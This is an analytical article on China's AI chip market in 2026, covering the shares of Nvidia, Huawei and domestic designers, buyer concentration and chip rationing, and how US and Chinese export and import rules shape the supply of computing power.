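Nvidia still shipped more AI accelerators in China than any other company in the first half of 2026, but Huawei was close behind. The market research firm IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips, or 34 per cent of the market, and 572,000 from Huawei, or 28 per cent. T-Head had 7 per cent, Cambricon 5, Kunlunxin 4 and Hygon 3, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). The biggest buyers are China's large internet companies, including Alibaba, which controls T-Head, and Baidu, which controls Kunlunxin. Smaller AI developers wait for chips or rent them.

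### The sellers

Nvidia shipped about 1.2 million chips in the first half of 2025, and a year later its volume was 44 per cent lower. Huawei's rose from a little over 300,000. IDC also counts "non-GPU" accelerators, which are chips that don't descend from graphics processors and include Huawei's. About 1.016 million of these shipped, more than the number of GPUs, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investor blog's summary of the same report, puts their growth at about 80 per cent and the whole market at 2.008 million chips. Non-GPU shipments therefore rose by about 450,000 while Nvidia's fell by about 530,000. Chinese designers made up most of Nvidia's decline in number of chips, though not necessarily in computing power.

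The six named firms held 81 per cent of the market, and AMD and smaller Chinese designers such as MetaX and Moore Threads held the rest. Chinese firms therefore held between 47 and 66 per cent. If AMD kept its 2025 share of 4 per cent, the Chinese total was about 62 per cent. Li (2026) reached a similar conclusion in July in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*.

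Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each firm's percentage share and adds up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and five equal firms score 2,000. For the first half of 2026:

34² + 28² + 7² + 5² + 4² + 3² = 2,039

The unnamed firms would add about 55 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index if none of them is larger than Hygon. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and China's accelerator market is above that level. It was far more concentrated a year earlier. The full-year 2025 shares in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* give an index of about 3,520, mostly because Nvidia had 55 per cent of the market.

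The index is calculated as if every buyer could choose among all the sellers. A buyer has fewer options if it can't get Nvidia chips or the government discourages it from using them. Among Chinese chips alone, Huawei had 49 per cent of 2025 shipments and the index was about 2,830.

### Why the market shares disagree

Several public statements seem to contradict IDC. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2026 that the company's share in China was zero. He told the Associated Press, in an interview reproduced in ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), that it had been about 95 per cent before US export controls. In September, Huawei's Eric Xu said that Ascend chips had overtaken Nvidia's in sales in China. Analysts at TrendForce and the investment firm Bernstein expect Chinese chips to take almost the whole market.

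| Source | What it measures | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | accelerators shipped | Nvidia 55%, Chinese firms 41% | Nvidia 34%, Chinese firms 47–66% (first half) |
| Bernstein | accelerator market | Nvidia 40% | Nvidia 8% (forecast) |
| TrendForce, June | AI server market | foreign 34%, Chinese 66% | foreign 21%, Chinese 79% (forecast) |
| TrendForce, August | accelerator market | | Chinese 90% (forecast) |
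| Huang, May | probably Nvidia's own sales | | Nvidia zero |
| Xu, September | sales, on Huawei's data | | Huawei ahead of Nvidia |

Huang was probably talking about what Nvidia itself sells. Tom's Hardware notes that the company officially shipped no new accelerators to Chinese clients in the first half of the year, though some reached China unofficially. *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), from the news site 凤凰网, reports that IDC did not specify which products make up its 678,000 chips, or whether they include the advanced B200 and B300. That is a very large number to arrive through unofficial channels in six months, so IDC may also be counting weaker cards, or chips that Nvidia sold earlier to server makers.

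Xu's statement is easier to reconcile with IDC's count. Xu conceded that Nvidia's share is hard to measure and relied on data Huawei had gathered, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). The statement came three months after IDC's period ended. If Huawei makes the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026, it has to ship more than 900,000 in the second half, and Nvidia's lead of 106,000 could have disappeared over the summer. Huawei could also have been ahead in revenue earlier if many of Nvidia's chips were cheap.

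The forecasts are harder to defend. Nvidia's first-half shipments alone will make up at least 10 per cent of the year's total unless the market exceeds 6.8 million chips. Buyers would need to take more than 4.8 million in the second half, after 2 million in the first, and Nvidia would have to ship nothing more. Bernstein's forecast of 8 per cent requires an even larger market. By IDC's count, Chinese designers therefore can't reach 90 per cent in 2026, though they might in a later quarter if Nvidia's shipments stop.

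Much of the disagreement between forecasts starts with the figures for 2025. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that TrendForce put foreign suppliers at 34 per cent of the AI server market that year. IDC's figures put Nvidia and AMD at 59 per cent of accelerators. If both firms had counted the same 1.65 million Chinese chips, TrendForce's share would imply only about 850,000 foreign ones, compared with IDC's 2.36 million. TrendForce may leave out weaker or unofficially imported Nvidia cards, or its server-based measure may give them less weight.

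TrendForce and IDC agree much more closely on how the Chinese chips divide among suppliers. TrendForce gave chips designed by internet companies 20 per cent of the 2025 market and other Chinese suppliers 46 per cent, so the internet companies had 30 per cent of all Chinese chips. IDC's comparable figure, for T-Head and Kunlunxin together, was 23 per cent. Estimates of Huawei's output are closer still, with IDC counting 812,000 chips shipped in 2025 and Epoch AI estimating 800,000. The least certain figure behind all these market shares is the number of Nvidia chips entering China.

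### Units, computing power and revenue

Chips differ in performance, so chip counts don't measure computing power. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with earlier US export rules, has about 15 per cent of an H100's peak FP8 performance, while the H200 matches the H100. Nvidia's 678,000 chips would therefore equal about 100,000 H100s if they were all H20s, and 678,000 if they were all H200s. Huawei's 572,000 chips would equal about 340,000 H100s, assuming the mix of models that Epoch AI estimates for the whole of 2026. Huawei may therefore have supplied anywhere from half to more than three times as much computing power as Nvidia.

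The same problem affects comparisons among Chinese firms. Epoch AI attributes 80 per cent of domestic AI computing production to Huawei, but IDC put Huawei's share of domestic chips at 49 per cent in 2025. Both figures can be right only if the average chip from the other Chinese designers has about a quarter of the computing power of an average Ascend. That is possible, because many of them sell small cards for inference, but a quarter seems low for firms that also sell training chips. Huawei's share of computing power may therefore be somewhat less than 80 per cent.

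Hygon forecast revenue of RMB 8.5 billion to 9.3 billion for the first half of 2026 (Cao, 2026, *Chinese Nvidia alternatives project massive sales as AI chip demand surges*). Cambricon's was RMB 6 billion, and Moore Threads forecast up to RMB 1.75 billion. Cambricon shipped more accelerators than Hygon, but Hygon also sells ordinary server processors, so its total revenue is a poor guide to its AI business.

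Cambricon's figures are easier to interpret because chips and systems for data centres made up more than 99 per cent of its revenue in 2025, according to 环球网's *寒武纪2025年净利20.59亿元首度扭亏 拟分红6.32亿元* (2026). Revenue rose 453 per cent that year to RMB 6.5 billion, as reported in the company's annual report, 寒武纪's *2025年年度报告* (2026). Dividing that by IDC's figure of 116,000 chips gives about RMB 56,000 a chip. The same calculation for the first half of 2026 gives about RMB 60,000 ($8,900), with a margin of error of roughly a tenth because the 5 per cent share IDC reports is rounded.

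Huawei does not report Ascend revenue separately. Its 572,000 chips would have brought in about $5 billion in six months at Cambricon's average price, or more than $11 billion at the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for the 950DT. This range is only a rough guide because neither price fits all of Huawei's models.

### Designers with one dominant customer

One customer provided about 80 per cent of Cambricon's revenue in the first half of 2025, and the top five together provided 94 per cent (Peddie 2026, *Cambricon doubles revenue on domestic AI demand*). Chinese media identify the largest customer as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Cambricon has not disclosed whether it has since become less dependent on a few customers.

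There are some signs that Cambricon has tried to rely less on ByteDance. In its interim report for 2026, the company attributes most of its growth to finance and internet customers (卜, 2026, *寒武纪上半年营收、净利双双翻倍*). Banks use the chips to train and run large models for their own operations. Cambricon also sells to shops that want to count visitors and prevent theft, but these orders are small. Sales to finance would have to grow a great deal to matter next to sales to ByteDance. Even if ByteDance's share of revenue had fallen from 80 to 60 per cent by the first half of 2026, its purchases would still have risen by more than half, because Cambricon's total revenue doubled.

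Kunlunxin's main customer is its parent, Baidu, which held 57.67 per cent of the company in May 2026, when Kunlunxin began preparing for a listing in Shanghai, according to DoNews' *昆仑芯*. Kunlunxin had already applied to list in Hong Kong, but that filing is confidential, so the public figures on its customers come from investment banks. *昆仑芯为何需要一场「带货式」IPO？* (降噪NoNoise, 2026) cites estimates that about 40 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from outside Baidu. The banks put total 2025 revenue at about RMB 3.5 billion and expect RMB 6.6 billion in 2026. Earlier press reports gave only "over RMB 2 billion" for 2025, so the size of the business is uncertain.

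Kunlunxin's outside customers include China Merchants Bank, China Southern Power Grid, the carmaker Geely and the phone maker vivo. Since the start of 2025 it has delivered several clusters of more than 10,000 P800 chips, according to 钛媒体's *百度高管回应昆仑芯上市进展*. Its smallest deliveries were a few dozen chips. One or two large clusters can account for much of a year's outside sales, so the 40 per cent could change quickly.

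T-Head depends even more on its parent, Alibaba. Its chips reach outside customers mainly through Alibaba Cloud, as 降噪NoNoise explains, so these customers usually rent the chips rather than buy them. When a rental contract ends, Alibaba can use the chips for its own Qwen models.

These arrangements leave far fewer chips on the open market than the market shares suggest. The table applies each designer's latest known customer split to its share of shipments in the first half of 2026. It assumes that a buyer's share of a designer's revenue equals its share of that designer's chips.

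| Designer | Share of China's market | Main buyer | Main buyer's share of sales | Left for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 28% | none known | | 28% |
| T-Head | 7% | Alibaba | nearly all, including chips it rents out | about 0% |
| Cambricon | 5% | probably ByteDance | about 80% | 1% |
| Kunlunxin | 4% | Baidu | about 60% | 1.6% |
| Hygon | 3% | none known | | 3% |

The four designers other than Huawei each have one main buyer, and those buyers together take about 70 per cent of the four designers' chips. Huawei supplies about five-sixths of what is left for everyone else. Counting smaller designers outside the table would reduce that share, but Huawei would still have more than half even if they supplied the entire remaining 19 per cent of the market. A company without its own chip designer or a very large contract therefore depends mainly on Huawei. Huawei also keeps some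 Ascends for its own cloud service, so it sells somewhat fewer to others than the table implies.

### The largest buyers

ByteDance has placed the largest order on record with a Chinese chip designer other than Huawei. It pre-ordered about 200,000 of Cambricon's Siyuan 590 chips, according to a report in the business magazine Caixin cited by Peddie. That is nearly twice as many as Cambricon shipped in all of 2025, and about a year's output at the early-2026 rate. At RMB 60,000 each, the order would be worth RMB 12 billion. ByteDance is also designing its own chip and has reportedly considered buying from Kunlunxin.

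Alibaba has its own chip unit, T-Head, but analysts expect it to become a significant customer of Cambricon too. T-Head shipped about 140,000 chips in the first half of 2026, roughly its 2025 pace, while Huawei's shipments grew by more than 80 per cent. If T-Head can't grow fast enough to supply both Alibaba's own models and its cloud customers, Alibaba will have to buy from T-Head's competitors or turn customers away.

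Tencent, the owner of WeChat, has no comparable in-house supplier. 杨 (2026) reports in *消息称百度旗下昆仑芯瞄准 500 亿美元估值，计划赴港 IPO* that, according to one person familiar with the matter, Tencent was already a customer of Kunlunxin, Baidu's chip subsidiary. Tencent and Baidu compete in cloud computing and AI models, so the purchase suggests that Tencent needs chips badly enough to help finance a competitor. It also gives Kunlunxin some knowledge of how much computing power Tencent is adding.

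Baidu started designing its own chips early because buying them was expensive. Its founder, Robin Li, said that other firms' chips cost $10,000 each while Baidu could make its own for RMB 20,000, or about $3,000, according to *AI时代，百度终于押对了？* (伯虎财经, 2026). The saving is smaller than this if the RMB 20,000 leaves out design costs, which Baidu has to spread over fewer chips than Nvidia does. But the comparison explains why a company that buys accelerators every year would want to own a chip designer.

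State-owned telecom carriers are another large group of buyers. Cambricon said it deployed chips at scale with carriers, finance companies and internet companies in 2025. DoNews reported that China Mobile gave Kunlunxin an order worth about RMB 1 billion. Kunlunxin is trying to prove that it can survive without its parent, Baidu, and this order equals more than two-thirds of the RMB 1.4 billion that the banks' estimates imply for all its sales outside Baidu in 2025.

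Publicly funded computing centres may need far more chips. Tom's Hardware reports a draft plan to spend $295 billion on a national grid of AI data centres, with 80 per cent of the chips made in China. If a tenth of that money went on domestic accelerators at Cambricon's average price, it would buy about 3.3 million, twice as many as all Chinese designers shipped in 2025. Such spending would take years, but public centres would then be competing directly with internet companies for the same chips.

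### How sellers ration scarce chips

Sellers of AI chips in China have raised prices, but not by enough to eliminate the queue, and they also choose customers in other ways. Buyers such as DeepSeek, a leading developer of open-weight models, face waits of more than a year for the latest chips, according to Maybank analyst Benjamin Ho (cited in Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *China's AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs*). A developer that ordered Huawei's 950DT at the end of 2026 and waited a year would receive it after both versions of its successor had gone on sale.

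Chip designers have reason to favor buyers that place large, long-term orders. A designer has to reserve wafers and memory months before it can deliver a chip, and a buyer that commits to 200,000 chips gives it a reason to do so. A start-up that needs 2,000 chips and may need none next year offers much less certainty. The large buyer also has engineers who can adapt software to the chip and report faults, which helps the designer sell to others later.

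Some buyers pay in advance. Cambricon's contract liabilities, which are mostly payments for goods it has not yet delivered, rose from RMB 1 million at the end of 2025 to RMB 396 million in March 2026, according to 降噪NoNoise. The March figure is still only about 14 per cent of one quarter's revenue and 3 per cent of the likely value of ByteDance's order. Cambricon still finances most of the chips it is preparing to sell.

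Cambricon's inventory rose from RMB 4.9 billion at the end of 2025 to RMB 8.2 billion in June 2026 and RMB 11.7 billion in September. If it sells everything in stock at its recent profit margin, its revenue from those sales will be about RMB 26 billion, nearly three times its revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Some of the stock could lose its value if customers prefer newer chips, but weak demand probably didn't cause the increase. 财新网's *寒武纪上半年净利润同比翻倍 营收增速逐季放缓* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley found Cambricon was delivering fewer chips than expected, perhaps because manufacturing capacity and memory were limited. When a designer has bought wafers but lacks memory, its inventory grows while customers wait for chips.

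Cambricon's uneven growth also suggests irregular supply. *Chinese chipmaker Cabricon sees slowing of growth* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that revenue grew by about 160 per cent in the first quarter and 76 per cent in the second, and mentions both rising competition and limited supply. Revenue then grew by 104 per cent in the third quarter. At RMB 60,000 a chip, the nine-month revenue of RMB 9.5 billion corresponds to about 160,000 chips, roughly a third of the company's reported target of 500,000 for the year.

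Kunlunxin asked would-be investors in its stock market listing to buy chips worth three to seven times the value of the shares they wanted, according to The Straits Times' *Baidu's AI chip unit Kunlunxin targets $64.6 billion Hong Kong IPO* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. *昆仑芯IPO，该轮到百度挑队友了* (超聚焦, 2026) gives an example in which RMB 10 million of shares required buying RMB 70 million of chips. The target valuation is US$50 billion (the S$64.6 billion in the Straits Times headline), more than Baidu itself was worth at the time.

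Kunlunxin could hardly enforce such a rule on everyone. For every $1 billion of shares, investors would have to buy $3 billion to $7 billion of chips, and the banks expect its total revenue to be only about $1 billion in 2026. A chip investor told 降噪NoNoise that the request set no deadline or minimum amount and was closer to a statement of intent, which fits these figures better. Even so, the request shows how much the shortage favours sellers. Kunlunxin wants customers to order chips to get shares, whereas in October 2025 the American chipmaker AMD attracted a very large chip order from OpenAI by giving it the right to acquire up to about 10 per cent of AMD's shares.

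The government also influences who buys from whom. According to Peddie, Huawei and Cambricon are the only two companies on its approved procurement list for AI hardware, and Nvidia was not on it in early 2026. Officials have also urged private companies to use Chinese chips and held back some imports of Nvidia chips. This guidance increases demand for domestic chips but not their supply. Public bodies that follow the list effectively have even less choice, because Cambricon probably sells most of its chips to ByteDance.

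### Why start-ups rent from rivals

Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, and MiniMax have no chip subsidiary and no large network of data centres. Ho considers such start-ups the most vulnerable to the shortage, because they would have to rent computing power from their rivals. Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba invested early in data centres and hardware, and Ho thinks they are the best placed.

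A start-up that wanted its own chips would have to wait for them, find a building with enough power and cooling, and pay for everything before its model earned any money. A cloud company already has the building and can spread the cost over many customers. Renting is normal for young AI companies elsewhere too. The difficulty in China is that the main cloud providers (Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance and Huawei) all develop their own models, so they compete with the start-ups that rent from them.

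When chips are plentiful, a cloud company gains little by refusing to rent to a competing start-up, which can go elsewhere. In a shortage, every chip it rents out is one its own researchers can't use. It can raise the rent, offer older chips or decline to renew a contract, even if it doesn't mean to harm the start-up. New US limits on renting computing power abroad make these decisions more important, and Ho expects fierce competition for the computing power available in China.

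Cloud companies also have reasons to keep renting chips to start-ups. The rental income pays for their data centres, and a popular start-up model brings other customers to the cloud that hosts it. Alibaba has invested in both Moonshot and MiniMax, so it profits if they do well. These ties make a sudden cut-off less likely, but they give the start-ups little protection if Alibaba needs the chips for its own Qwen models.

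### Prices and bargaining power

Cambricon's gross margin was near 55 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to *Cambricon AI chip revenue doubles as China demand surges* (Li, 2026), so customers paid more than twice the direct cost of making the product. Nvidia's margin was higher, at 75 per cent in its 2025 financial year, but Nvidia has a much better chip and much better manufacturing yields. Peddie reports yields near 20 per cent for Cambricon's chips at SMIC. Cambricon's 55 per cent margin despite such low yields suggests that its customers have few alternatives.

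Those customers still have some bargaining power. If ByteDance still provides 80 per cent of Cambricon's revenue and moved half of its orders elsewhere, Cambricon would have to find new buyers for 40 per cent of its output. It could probably do so within months during a shortage, but not if chips were plentiful, when ByteDance could also demand a much lower price. Cambricon's target of at least RMB 100 billion in total revenue from 2026 to 2028 therefore depends on both how many chips it can make and how long chips stay scarce.

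Average revenue per chip rose by about 7 per cent between 2025 and the first half of 2026, although rounding in IDC's share figure means it could have risen by as much as 19 per cent or fallen slightly. Cambricon and other designers have since reportedly raised prices by 20 to 50 per cent. Large customers may have fixed their prices in earlier orders, in which case smaller buyers would initially pay most of the increase.

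Designing their own chips lets the largest buyers keep the supplier's margin. 超聚焦 gives price and a better fit with their own software as the main reasons Alibaba built T-Head and ByteDance supported Cambricon. At Cambricon's recent margin, a buyer of 200,000 chips pays about RMB 6.6 billion more than they cost to make, enough to fund a large design team. ByteDance's own chip could therefore reduce Cambricon's sales within a few years.

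A ByteDance chip would do much less to relieve the shortage, because it would need wafers and memory from the same few Chinese factories unless ByteDance could have it made abroad. If ByteDance took over the capacity that now makes its Cambricon chips, other buyers would be unaffected. If it reserved additional capacity, Huawei and the smaller designers would have less, and the companies that depend on them would wait longer for chips.

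## How do US and Chinese rules set the supply of foreign computing power?

Chinese firms need more domestic chips when they can't get enough foreign computing power, and both the US and Chinese governments limit that supply. US rules restrict which chips reach China and, since 19 November 2026, how much computing power data centres in other countries can rent to Chinese firms. Beijing restricts imports of chips that Washington has already agreed to license. In early November, about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting approval to enter the mainland. They have the same arithmetic performance as 600,000 H100s, or about two-thirds of the computing power Epoch AI expects Huawei's chip production to provide in 2026.

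### US controls from 2022 to 2025

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. It requires a licence to export certain goods and announces in advance how it will treat applications. For the best AI chips going to China, its usual policy has been a "presumption of denial", meaning it almost always refuses a licence.

In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences to export powerful AI chips to China, along with the machines that make advanced logic and memory chips. The limit on AI chips covered only those with both high arithmetic performance and fast links to other chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, an H100 with slower links. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed criterion and set the main limit at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, less than a third of the H800's TPP. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,400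 but high memory bandwidth.

The controls also apply to foundries outside the US. Under its "foreign direct product" rules, the US claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology or tools, and TSMC's factories use both. These rules cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, and the October 2022 controls extended them to advanced AI chips for other Chinese designers. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* added more for chipmaking equipment and put new controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). BIS said it aimed to impair the ability of certain countries and companies to produce advanced chips. Chinese firms rushed to stockpile Samsung's memory before this rule took effect.

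Huawei obtained millions of TSMC dies despite the ban. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* required foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless BIS has cleared its designer or the foundry can show otherwise. That same month, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* set out a worldwide licensing system. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework.

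The Trump administration halted sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). A data centre takes years to build and pay off, so a Chinese company planning one could hardly rely on the H20 even when sales were legal, because they might be halted again.

### Licences for the H200

On 15 January 2026 BIS moved Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) covers chips already on sale in the US that have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. The H200 is under both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second, while Nvidia's B300 is over both. The new policy therefore allows case-by-case approval of a chip with about twice the arithmetic performance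 of Huawei's newest, the Ascend 950DT, which has a TPP of 8,000.

The licence conditions are strict. An exporter has to certify that the sale will not delay any American order or divert foundry capacity from American customers. China and Macau together can receive at most half as many units of a product as US customers have received. The Chinese buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory has to test samples in the US before export. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips enter the US on their way to China and are subject to a 25 per cent tariff, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. If the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong all came under these licences, US customers must have received at least 1.2 million.

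The easier policy applies only to buyers in China. BIS kept the presumption of denial for facilities that Chinese companies own in other countries. A company such as ByteDance could therefore seek H200s for a data centre in Shanghai but was unlikely to get a licence for its own site in Malaysia. If it wanted Nvidia chips there, it had to rent them from someone else.

### Beijing's limits on imports

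Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H200 chips needed import licences from China as well as US approval. In July 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described a growing group of licensed buyers and almost no deliveries. The first chips arrived in August, when China began to grant import licences case by case. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), the US allowed each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

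The Information reported in July that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could seek permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Officials wanted the companies to prioritize Chinese chips for inference, and might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total. This division makes sense if the government wants to support its own chip industry without giving up on leading models. Domestic chips are most competitive in inference, where serving a user's request takes far fewer chips working together than a training run does.

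The US had approved ten Chinese buyers by May. If each could buy 100,000 H200s, American licences allowed a million, at least five times the total that Beijing was reportedly prepared to admit. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters report based on unnamed sources. Hong Kong is a convenient place to store the rest. It counts as part of China under US export rules but has its own customs border with the mainland, so chips can be delivered there under an American licence without Beijing's import approval.

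Chinese buyers want more foreign computing power than they are getting. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $890,000) on the unofficial market, three times as much as a year earlier. That is about 750,000 yuan per H200, including its share of the server. Two of Huawei's 950DTs, which match one H200 in arithmetic, would cost about 270,000 yuan at Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 each, or about 430,000 yuan if that price doesn't already include Huawei's recent 60 per cent rise. Buyers evidently place a high value on the H200's faster memory and Nvidia's software.

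Large firms are also trying to buy weaker Nvidia cards that need no US licence. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. If each card has a TPP below 4,800, the order is equivalent to at most about 910,000 H100s, which could still be more than Huawei's output for 2026. But Beijing can block these cards too. In September 2025 Chinese regulators reportedly told large firms to cancel orders for an earlier card of this type, the RTX Pro 6000D.

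### Nvidia's halt

On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping China licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but it forecast none for the next quarter. According to AsiaOne, Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent.

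The $2.4 billion sales figure is much too small to include all 600,000 chips stockpiled in Hong Kong, since that would be only $4,000 per chip. At an assumed $25,000 each, it would pay for 96,000 H200s, close to the 100,000 that ten buyers would have received at 10,000 apiece. Nvidia may therefore still own most of the chips in Hong Kong, and with so many waiting it had little commercial reason to send more. If the halt applies only to new shipments, Beijing could still triple its reported ceiling of 200,000 by approving the stockpile. If Nvidia also refuses to release those chips, the supply of new H200s through official channels ends.

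Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the announcement and returned on 23 November. Two days later, Kok and colleagues still described access to Nvidia chips inside China as uncertain. Nvidia's board has formed a committee to oversee national security risks and export compliance. The consultant George Chen expects the company to become more cautious about China even with Huang in charge.

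### The rule on overseas data centres

Until November 2026, Chinese firms could legally rent chips abroad that they could not buy. BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chips stayed in Malaysia or Singapore, and only data crossed the border. The Treasury and the National Security Council, unusually, wrote the new rule on remote access, which BIS (2026) presents as a way to stop firms from using such rentals to get around the limits on physical shipments.

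The rule took effect on 19 November. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies based in China, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. The rule treats Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo the same way. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the requirement also applies when an operator switches existing chips to Chinese customers, even if it had no part in the original export.

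Since an H100 has a TPP of 15,832, the threshold in H100s is:

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758

For Nvidia's B300, which has a TPP of 54,000 in the FP4 format, the limit is only about 222 chips. A cluster at the limit can still train a useful model. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.79 million GPU-hours on H800s, which have the same peak arithmetic rate as H100s. At the same efficiency, 758 H100s could repeat that work in about five months. The leading models of 2026 need much larger clusters, so the rule affects them far more than small research projects.

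Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing a cluster among several buildings. BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", which are sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Three sites with 300 H100s each are well below the threshold individually, but if they are linked they count as 900 H100s, or about 14.2 million TPP. A Chinese firm could still rent small amounts from many unconnected operators. That might work for inference, since separate sites can answer separate requests, but it would work poorly for training a large model. Replacing a million H100s this way would take more than 1,300 sites.

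Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Under the rule, those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The main threat to a foreign operator is therefore the loss of future American chips, which matters a great deal to a company that plans to expand or replace its hardware. Morrison Foerster considers the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 give operators an obvious defence.

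Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt from this second requirement if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The rule also exempts recommendation systems for shops and social media, which may include some of the computing ByteDance uses for TikTok. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and further licence requirements.

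Another part of the rule makes it harder for foundries and packaging firms to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not restricted. Chinese internet companies that design their own accelerators would therefore have more trouble getting them made in Taiwan or South Korea, and would have to compete for SMIC's wafers instead.

Some suppliers and lenders reacted before any deadline passed. Kok and colleagues report that at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in South-east Asia, and that bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. Tencent and Alibaba warned investors of delays and possible cuts to their plans. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

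### How much computing power is at stake

Overseas data centres supply roughly 30 per cent of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms, according to Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, an independent Chinese advisory firm. Before the new rule, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, projected that this supply would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. Together, the two estimates imply that Chinese firms have access to about 3.3 million H100-equivalents, of which 2.3 million are in China. This total is rough because the two organisations may count different chips and contracts.

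| Computing power | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Made by Huawei in 2026 | 880,000 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Made by all Chinese designers in 2026 | 1.1 million | Epoch AI's estimates |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | 600,000 | Reuters' sources |
| Available overseas at the end of 2026 | 1 million | Institute for Progress |
| Overseas growth expected in 2027, before the rule | 1.8 million | Institute for Progress |

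The growth in foreign computing power that the rule puts at risk in 2027 is larger than the total computing power of the chips Chinese designers are making in 2026. Replacing it would take about 3.5 million Ascend 950DTs, eleven times as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The loss will be smaller if BIS grants many licences, and smaller still if Chinese firms find operators willing to hide their customers' identities. US officials already suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing Nvidia chips to China.

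### Do the controls speed up China's chip industry?

Huang has argued for years that US export controls harm the US. Giving up the Chinese market "is a disservice to our country", he said in April, as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The economic argument is that every customer Nvidia loses gives a Chinese designer revenue to spend on better chips. The customer's engineers also learn to program those chips, and once they have rewritten their software, they have less reason to return to Nvidia.

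Sales and investment support the argument. Huawei's shipments nearly doubled in a year, Cambricon's revenue rose more than fivefold in 2025, and Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent billions of dollars on chipmaking equipment in 2024. CXMT is perhaps the best example of controls speeding up manufacturing itself. Few customers would want its HBM3E if they could freely buy from SK Hynix, so CXMT would have much less reason to start production at such low yields and learn to improve them.

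But extra demand increases output only if factories can meet it. SMIC is running at 98 per cent of capacity, according to Maybank's Benjamin Ho. When Chinese designers can already sell every chip they make, blocking another Nvidia chip mostly makes buyers wait longer and pay more. The higher profits can pay for new factories, but these take years to build and need equipment that the US and its allies also restrict.

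Unlike the controls on finished chips, those on tools, foundries and HBM reduce what Chinese designers can make, at least for now. Before the HBM controls, Huawei could fit its chips with new memory from Samsung, but a shortage of HBM now limits its output. If the US had restricted only finished accelerators, Huawei would have had the same protected market and far better parts. The claim that controls help China's industry is therefore much more convincing for the controls on finished chips than for the others.

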